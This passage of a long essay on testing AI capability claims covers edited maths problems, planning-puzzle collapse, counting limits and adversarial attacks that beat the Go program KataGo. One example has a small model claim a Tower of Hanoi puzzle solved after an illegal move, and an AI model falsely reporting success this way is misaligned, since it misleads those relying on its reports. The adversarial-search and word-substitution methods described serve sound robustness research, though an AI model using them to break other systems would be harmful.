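Arithmetic is an auxiliary demand if the claim is that a model can work out which calculations to do. As in the letter-string dispute, researchers can reduce that demand with code. When Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short program for each problem and let a computer run it, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. Phi-2's drop on the new versions was no longer significant either, so its main difficulty was probably arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from training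 data. All the models were small by current standards and dated from 2024 or earlier.

### Irrelevant clauses

The largest falls in the Apple study came from adding a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The answer is

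44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The falls of "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract are in percentage points. Phi-3-mini went from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set to 18.0% on problems with an irrelevant clause, so it lost nearly four-fifths of its correct answers. Chance can't explain falls of this size, because Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on these problems than on the originals. Larger numbers don't explain them either, because GPT-4o's score dropped by 32 points even compared with versions that had the same range of numbers and no extra clause. Llama 3 8B still did badly when its prompt included eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem.

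Some of the clauses are more clearly irrelevant than others. I think 190 is clearly the right answer to the kiwi problem, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. But people usually mention a detail because it matters, so a pupil might suspect that the teacher wants the five small ones left out. Another problem asks what Liam should pay for school supplies, gives the current prices, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview used last year's prices and got $261.90, which is hard to defend. A third asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't change what anything cost, but the sentence makes it a condition of the question, so using it would be an understandable mistake.

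An informal rerun in March 2026 suggests that much of the fall in scores comes from clauses that may not be irrelevant. Apple hadn't released its problems, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new clauses and asked GPT-5.5 which were irrelevant. On the full set, scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses irrelevant, and on those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

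This isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.5 may have accepted the clauses that language models easily ignore. The falls were still indistinguishable from zero with a second AI judge that accepted about three times as many clauses, but that judge may have had the same bias. It would be better to give the problems to people, who also struggled with some of the altered false-belief stories, and keep only the clauses that almost nobody uses in the calculation.

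### Rerunning unchanged problems

Many models choose their words partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same question. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, the probability that it succeeds on only one of two runs is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Mirzadeh and colleagues avoided most of this variation by making the models always choose the most probable next token. OpenAI didn't allow that setting for the o1 models, whose answers to identical prompts varied.

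This randomness can make a harmless edit look damaging. Suppose a tester edits 100 problems that a model has just solved, and the model solves only 90 of the edited versions. If its success rate on each problem is 90%, it would also have solved about 90 of the unedited problems on a second attempt. Because the tester chose only problems the model had just solved, its score could only stay the same or fall.

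A tester can correct for this by rerunning the unchanged problems as a baseline. In the example with 200 problems, suppose a rerun of the originals moves nine problems from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right. The rerun changes 18 results, as many as the edit did. It would then be wrong to say the edit made the model less consistent, but the edit's uneven split of 14 to 4 would still be evidence that it made the model less accurate. Running each version several times is better, because the tester can then compare success rates on individual problems.

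### Testing many edits

A tester who tries enough harmless edits will eventually find one that seems harmful. With 20 independent edits that have no effect and a threshold of 0.05 for each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each edit would need a p-value below 0.0025. The p-value of 0.03 from the worked example would not meet this threshold. With 18 changed results, the split would have to be at least 16 to 2 to meet it.

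The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Długosz and colleagues also used, is slightly less strict. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real effects. Testing many models creates the same problem as testing many edits. Among 25 models that an edit doesn't affect, we'd expect about one to show a "significant" change at the 0.05 level.

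### Sensitivity to wording in 2026

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models on edited versions of eight benchmarks, including GSM8K. The edits included typing errors, split and merged words, extra spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, inserted emotional phrases, and paraphrased questions. In a check of sampled edits, 99.8% of the cases judged still contained all the crucial information.

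They report that average performance fell by up to about 21%. The largest fall in their main results was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, when the researchers padded the prompt with extra characters. These results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, only one of them in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points from misspelt or badly spaced words but only 0.4 from paraphrases. GPT-5, which the researchers limited to minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. Ordinary rewording therefore hardly affected Claude, and spelling errors lowered both models' scores more.

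For each kind of edit, the figures give the drop in score on the most harmful version, averaged over the benchmarks. Choosing the worst of several results exaggerates the typical effect and includes some random variation. Romanou and colleagues also found that a single edit changed the order of the models in 63% of cases, so a half-point lead is a poor reason to choose one model over another. But they ran each test only once, so we can't tell how often rerunning the unedited questions would also have changed the order.

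They also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The last term is large if the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of their versions. Its average score is 70%, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variance within questions is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The edits therefore account for about 24% of the total variance. In the study, the share was as high as one half for some models. Because there were no reruns, Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits. The effect can also be small even when the share is large, since a model that gets nearly everything right has very little total variance.

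*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on questions in which another model had either replaced words with synonyms or rearranged the sentences. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and rearrangement by 1.6. The researchers conclude that the models depend more on surface wording than on an abstract grasp of language.

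Some of their synonyms change more than the wording, however. One question asks for the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more vital to survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", but the edited version offers "Ladder of necessities". Students learn the theory by its name, so a well-prepared student might hesitate too. The rearranged sentences keep the original terms, so they are probably a fairer test, and they had a much smaller effect. The study used McNemar's test on nearly 16,000 MMLU questions, enough that even one model's drop of 0.9 points was highly significant. None of the study's three benchmarks was specifically about mathematics.

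A steady average can also hide changes that cancel out. If an edit turns 20 of 200 answers from right to wrong and another 20 from wrong to right, the score stays the same even though a fifth of the results have changed. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) similarly reports that paraphrasing had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four models that answer questions about images of tissue samples, but changed between 8% and 23% of their answers.

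*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) includes GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder problems. Stronger models, and versions that reason before answering, were more consistent in whether they got a problem right. The answers themselves still varied, and marking each one right or wrong can miss this. For example, a model that answers 185 kiwis for one wording and 180 for another is marked wrong both times.

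## Solving planning puzzles of increasing size

Adding conditions to a school mathematics problem makes it harder, but it is difficult to say by how much. In some planning puzzles, researchers can set the difficulty by changing a single number, such as how many discs the solver has to move, while keeping the rules the same. In June 2025, a group at Apple used such puzzles to argue that reasoning models break down beyond a certain difficulty. The group included Mirzadeh, who had led the study with the kiwi problem. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers too long for the models to write. Here the disputed claim was that models lack an ability, so the rival explanations are other reasons why the models might fail the puzzles.

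### The four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
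| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too | grows roughly in line with n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | grows roughly in line with n |

The model had to write the whole list of moves, which a simulator then carried out one by one. For the Tower of Hanoi, the simulator checked that the named disc was on top of its peg and that any disc it landed on was larger. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

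Checking every move matters because a wrong answer can look convincing. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven discs. Its answer included an illegal move at step 23, continued for another 40 steps and ended with the claim that all the discs had reached the last peg. The shortest solution takes 127 moves, so 63 were too few.

Shojaee and colleagues compared models that reason at length with similar models that don't. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. At each puzzle size, they analysed 25 answers from each of these models, which could write up to 64,000 tokens. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

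On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On larger ones, both kinds scored close to zero. The collapse began at seven or eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, at four checkers of each colour (24 moves) in Checker Jumping, and at three pairs (11 moves) in River Crossing. The reasoning models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, although most were far below their length limit.

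The researchers concluded that these models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity, and that current approaches may face fundamental barriers.

### Long answers and small errors

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the test. He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. He objected, among other things, that the Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers, and estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move. The last two columns below show the probability that a model lists every move correctly if it gets each move right 99.9% or 99% of the time and its errors are independent.

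| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect list at 99.9% per move | Perfect list at 99% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero | practically zero |

A limit of 64,000 tokens is therefore enough for the 12-disc solution but not the 13-disc one. With 15 discs, the list of moves is about five times too long. Writing a very long answer is an auxiliary demand, and no model could have met it with 15 discs. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs from the revised version of their paper.

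They replied that the collapse started at much smaller sizes, where the answer would easily fit. Lawsen accepts this in a corrected version of his comment, and suggests that the models cut their answers short well before they had to. He cites an informal test in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This might explain some failures, and perhaps some of the drop in the amount of reasoning. But stopping early doesn't explain illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first one typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight discs, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

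These early errors rule out a lack of room, but they don't rule out compounding. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, it will make its first error within 69 moves about half the time, however much longer the list is. In another Apple test, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the most probable next token every time. It failed at eight discs, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with its usual random choice. Randomness in choosing tokens therefore wasn't the main cause, but errors could still compound because a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

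A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs, but got past move 100 with 10. More discs shouldn't make the first moves harder unless the model is using a less reliable method on the larger puzzle.

### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's strongest objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles are impossible. The Apple researchers used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, and a boat that size cannot get six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules.

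The reason is that whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. Suppose there are six pairs. At most three agents can make the first crossing. Unless all of them return, a complete pair has to bring the boat back, leaving at most two agents across. Another pair can cross, but then a pair has to come back again. Every time the boat returns, at least four agents are on the starting bank. To get any further, all of them would have to cross at once, but the boat holds only three. With five pairs, only three agents are left, so they can cross together. A boat for four can take two pairs over and bring one back, so the puzzle can be solved for any number of pairs.

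The test counted every answer to an impossible puzzle as a failure. Lawsen says that models were penalised for correctly recognising that there was no solution, though he doesn't say how often they did. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised paper, calling them less suitable for testing planning. They point out that their models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, often by the fourth move of an 11-move solution. Because the three-pair puzzle has a short solution, these failures are much better evidence of a real weakness than anything from the larger Hanoi puzzles.

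Not all reasoning models had this weakness, though. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings, with ten attempts at each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because the larger puzzle can be solved by repeating a short routine, while the smaller ones have very few safe moves.

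### Programs, supplied methods and single steps

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy using fewer than 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. He takes the result as a sign that the models understood the method and had failed only because they had to write out the moves.

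The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could write the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues give this as a reason for not allowing tools, and compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. But their test required more than understanding, because a student who knows how to integrate can still make a mistake on the hundredth line. Stating a method and carrying it out a thousand times without an error are different capabilities, and each side had tested only one.

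The Apple researchers tried supplying the method, and accuracy hardly changed on either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. They found this surprising because following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out the moves rather than planning them. The Checker Jumping result is less informative. The supplied method was a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so following it may be no easier than solving the puzzle unaided.

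Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, giving it the current position each time, and it still began to struggle at around eight discs. This suggests that long answers aren't the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth without breaking a rule or finishing. Restarting from the middle adds another difficulty, because the model has to work out which part of the routine comes next.

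Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, and gave them the best strategy for both puzzles. They got more reliable results by asking for one move at a time in separate requests. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step, low enough to correct by asking several times and taking a vote. On larger Checker Jumping puzzles, the models made almost no errors on most steps but got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes such steps worse, because if a model gives the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time, the wrong move will nearly always win a large vote.

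When repeated answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out the next eight moves from the current and previous positions, then vote. With this procedure, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves), and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 of each colour (323 moves). Neither model could run code, but an outside program kept track of the position and managed the votes. These results are strong evidence against a fixed barrier at four checkers, although the models had considerable help.

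### What a sudden collapse means

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. They report that accuracy fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle. They assume that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning, so they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts.

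Their own formula for compounding errors makes this a weak inference. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a model that follows the right method with a small, constant error rate per move can go from usually succeeding to almost always failing when only a few discs are added.

Accumulating errors can produce an even steeper fall. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a puzzle with ten discs. They relabelled the discs at random, so that a memorised list would be wrong, and supplied a simple rule for choosing each disc. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They explain this by supposing that the models give slightly too much weight to irrelevant parts of the text, and that these small errors build up until they cross a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, accuracy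 is

1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the rate of these small errors. Suppose accuracy is 50% at 100 moves. A constant, independent error rate would then give 84% at 25 moves and 25% at 200. This formula gives almost 100% and 16%. The full formula, which has a second adjustable number, fitted most of their eight tasks well, whereas they found that independent errors fitted poorly.

A good fit doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right. But these models had a rule to follow, so their failures can't be due to not finding a plan. Raju and Netrapalli therefore reject the idea that reasoning collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues could reply that following a rule reliably is part of reasoning. The dispute is now largely about what "reasoning" means, because both sides agree that the models make mistakes when they carry out long procedures by themselves.

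### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, used a much simpler task. They showed a model a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, and asked how many there were. The task requires no knowledge or planning, and the answer is a single number rather than a long list. They increased the length step by step to find the point at which exact counts no longer made up most of the model's answers.

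The researchers tested 205 models, some of them both with and without reasoning. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, among cases where they could locate a limit. Claude Fable 5, one of the stronger models, reached 317. The median limit rose only 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest groups of models, while the amount of text that models could accept grew about 80-fold.

Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of row lengths only a tenth as large as the limit. If errors on each item were independent, the row would have to become about seven times longer to produce the same fall, so the counting failures don't come from independent errors accumulating item by item. Some wrong answers were off by exactly 100.

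Reasoning didn't help overall. In 77 models tested with reasoning both on and off, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Sixteen of the reasoning models had run out of tokens, but allowing four times as many raised their limits by a median of only about a dozen items. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help little here because nothing distinguishes the fiftieth "a" from the fifty-first, so a model can't tie a note to its place in the row. This would also explain why reasoning helped much more when models had to track objects with names.

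The exact limit depends on the format. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 with section signs (§). Someone who tried only the second format would badly underestimate the model. But the ranking of the 16 models stayed much the same across 11 formats.

These results refute the claim that the tested models can count long rows exactly without tools. They don't show that the models can't reason, and a model that can run code would have little trouble with the task. Dai and Fan propose that the test measures an ability to keep track of a long task. After looking at 66 benchmarks, they found that across 24 models the limit correlates with how long a task a model can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. They present the connection as a hypothesis.

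### Checks before raising the difficulty

Testing a model on puzzles of increasing size can show where it starts to fail under particular conditions. If the tester changes one condition while keeping the size the same, such as allowing code or supplying the method, the change in score shows how much that condition matters. The way scores fall as puzzles grow is much weaker evidence about the cause, because too little room to write out the answer and a single hard step can both bring scores down to zero.

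The tester should first run an ordinary search program on every puzzle to check that it has a solution. For six pairs and a boat, there are only 2¹³, or 8,192, ways to arrange the people and the boat between the banks, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. Impossible puzzles can still be useful if the instructions allow "no solution" as an answer and the grader accepts it.

The output limit has to leave room for the model's reasoning as well as its final list of moves. Answers that stop early should be counted separately from answers with illegal moves, since the two suggest different problems.

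The grader needs testing too, with correct solutions and with deliberately illegal ones. Utsho and colleagues' published program for Checker Jumping checks that a checker jumps over an occupied space, but not that the piece there is the other colour. It would therefore accept some illegal jumps, though this may not have affected any of their results. The instructions should also match the grading criteria. Lawsen points out that Apple's original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be far harder to find than a valid one, while the grader accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instructions could have been solving a harder problem than the one the researchers were scoring.

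## Playing Go above human level

Ullman wrote his altered stories by hand. A tester can instead train a second program to look for failures, which is called adversarial search. In 2022, researchers used this method on the Go program KataGo and found a way to beat it. As far as they knew, nobody had exploited this weakness in KataGo's three years of public use.

### The claim about KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Players score by surrounding territory, and the game ends when one player passes and the other then passes too.

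KataGo, a Go program David Wu published in 2019, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the probability of winning. Before each move, it also searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

The claim is that KataGo plays better than any human. The evidence is strong but mostly indirect. An older program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and an early KataGo network was slightly stronger than ELF. From results like these, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the best KataGo network of the time played like a weak professional without any search and better than any human above 128 visits. At 512 visits, they put its rating at about 4,500, when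 the top human's was 3,845. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is d points ahead should win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 655 points, that is about 98%.

The estimate adds up rating gaps along a chain of opponents. It assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The attack on KataGo produced an exception to this.

### Training an adversary

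Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network, the adversary, only to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could place stones or pass, like any other player. It could also run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads the program can, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It also searched ahead before each move, using its own network to look for good moves on its turns and KataGo's network to supply the replies. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply well, so it tends to reject a trap that a good player would escape. This search could find traps that worked on KataGo in particular.

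An untrained network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and have little to learn from. So the researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger one each time it was winning more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the 2022 network playing without search, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits. The main adversary played about a million training games and used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

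### The passing trick

The first adversary, which the researchers described in November 2022, won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered across the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

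Before people score a game, they agree on which stones have no chance of escaping capture and remove them. Scoring these games that way would have given KataGo an easy win. Critics therefore suggested that KataGo had passed because its training or settings made it play as a person would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the optional features for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on the rules they used. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that KataGo would win by an average of 135 points, when it was one move from losing by 86.

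KataGo was therefore making real mistakes under the rules of the test. But the critics' objection was reasonable, because people who call KataGo superhuman are talking about Go as humans play it. The trick also stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits of search.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the patched version, which confirms that it had been winning because KataGo passed. The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched version.

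### The cyclic attack

The new adversary wins by capturing stones, so the result doesn't depend on how the players treat dead stones at the end. It first sets up a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside, often while KataGo is far ahead, and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The researchers think that in one game they analyse, someone who had played for only a few months might have saved the ring.

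This adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to beat top professionals.

Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone and doesn't detect when that information has gone all the way round a ring. It would then count the same liberties several times and treat the ring as very safe. If he is right, KataGo relies on a shortcut that rarely fails in ordinary games, because rings are uncommon.

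Wang and colleagues tested the role of the ring by editing board positions. In one position from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. The best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Such an edit is the Go equivalent of a meaning-preserving edit to text, though they tried it on only a few positions.

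### Checks on the result

The adversary beats KataGo, which is stronger than professionals, without being a better Go player overall. One of the researchers, a novice, played against the adversary and won. The researchers also put it on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The adversary also played two other strong programs without further training. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

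Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a Go server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. The weakness is therefore a general pattern that a person can learn, rather than one exact sequence of moves.

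More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

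Weaker attacks would have missed the problem. Wang and colleagues also tried simple fixed strategies, such as playing random moves near the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves, and none worked well once KataGo had even four visits. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a similar difference between search methods for models that generate moves in a board game. The best method steered the model directly towards illegal moves, while another did about as well as random moves. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of robustness, unless the same method has found failures in similar systems.

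### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat a new KataGo network using search, winning none of 400 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. They trained new adversaries against each.

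| Repair | New adversary's strategy | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice on attack positions, up to December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Practice on attack positions, up to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| Practice on more attack positions, up to May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring around a very small group | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
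| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Long ring with many loose stones | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Different network architecture | Ring around small groups on a crowded board | 78% at 65,536 visits |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then tries to recapture, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, so it had that information.

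Wu added positions from the first two attacks in the table to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero, and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary further, using less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it learned to win with a larger ring.

For the second repair, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had seen, but a new adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, still won most games at 512 visits, though very few at 4,096. The repair also appears to have made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, since the original beat the repaired version in 66% of games with 4,096 visits each.

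KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues tried a third repair, training a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the top humans. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536. The weakness can therefore arise without convolution. They now suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same weaknesses.

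Both kinds of retraining protected KataGo well against attacks already used in its training, and some new attacks took more compute to find. The program with the new architecture still lost to ring attacks. None of the three repairs prevented new attacks. The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, so these results may not apply to current versions.

The same thing happened outside Go when *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak point.

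### Average and worst-case ability

Let w(o) be the probability that KataGo beats an opponent o. Its average ability and its worst-case ability are then

average = E[w(o)], over the opponents it ordinarily meets

worst case = min w(o), over all the opponents allowed

The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games, so KataGo's worst-case win rate at 4,096 visits is probably at most about 3%. Its average win rate hardly changes unless many opponents play this way.

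The worst case depends on which opponents the claim allows. If they include a perfect player, every program will do badly. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a standard called human robustness. A program meets it if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and, without hindsight, consistently get a much better result. KataGo fails because an amateur could defeat the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

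Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on which of these abilities the claim is about. It can beat the best professionals in ordinary games, and it can't be doing so from memorised answers, since nearly every game soon reaches a new position. But the claim that no human can beat it is false, because Pelrine did. A player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games can still rely on it most of the time, but someone who bets on it to beat every opponent could lose a lot of money.

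Comparing KataGo with humans is fair for these positions, because amateurs can avoid this trap without special training and a person who kept losing in the same way would change tactics. The comparison would be unfair as a general test of who has more weaknesses. People probably have exploitable habits too, but no human champion has had to face an opponent trained on a million games against a frozen copy of them.

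It is less clear how many weaknesses Go programs have. A contributor to the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* distinguishes a program with one or two bugs that more training could remove from one with an endless supply of bugs. Most of the later attacks were variants of the ring, which suggests a single weakness that is hard to remove. The gift attack is evidence of others, but two kinds of attack are too few to tell how many there are.

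Testing for the worst case can also reduce apparent gains in average performance. *AIChilles* (2026) examined programs that an AI system had repeatedly rewritten to improve their benchmark scores. The researchers searched for inputs on which each new version did worse than the original, and penalised any version for which they found one. The measured improvements often shrank, and in some applications disappeared.

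### Searching for failures in text

Researchers can search for a text model's failures in much the same way. In automatic word substitution, a program deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the model's answer. It then tries synonyms for those words and keeps the replacements that make the right answer less likely, until the model gets the question wrong. Another method has a language model write test questions, then write more like the ones that caused failures. This takes little work, but people need to check the questions for errors. A third method keeps only the test items that a chosen model gets wrong.

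All three methods can find real weaknesses, but the failure rate on the resulting items is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose each harmless edit to a question has a 2% chance of making the model fail, independently of the others. A program that tries up to 50 edits per question will find a failure for 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of questions, and that figure rises with the number of edits allowed. Selecting items because one model fails them also distorts comparisons between models. If models A and B each get 90% of questions right and their errors are independent, A will score zero and B about 90% on a test made only of the questions A got wrong.

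A tester can sometimes correct for this. Suppose a search shows that an email classifier has trouble with negations. The tester draws 500 new emails with negations and 500 without, and the model misclassifies 60% of the first group and 1% of the second. Its failure rate on the whole test is 30.5%. If only 2% of real emails contain negations, its failure rate in ordinary use is about 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 1%, or 2.2%. The correction works only if the tester knows how common each kind of email is and didn't choose emails within either group because the model failed on them.

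## Predicting people's choices in psychology experiments

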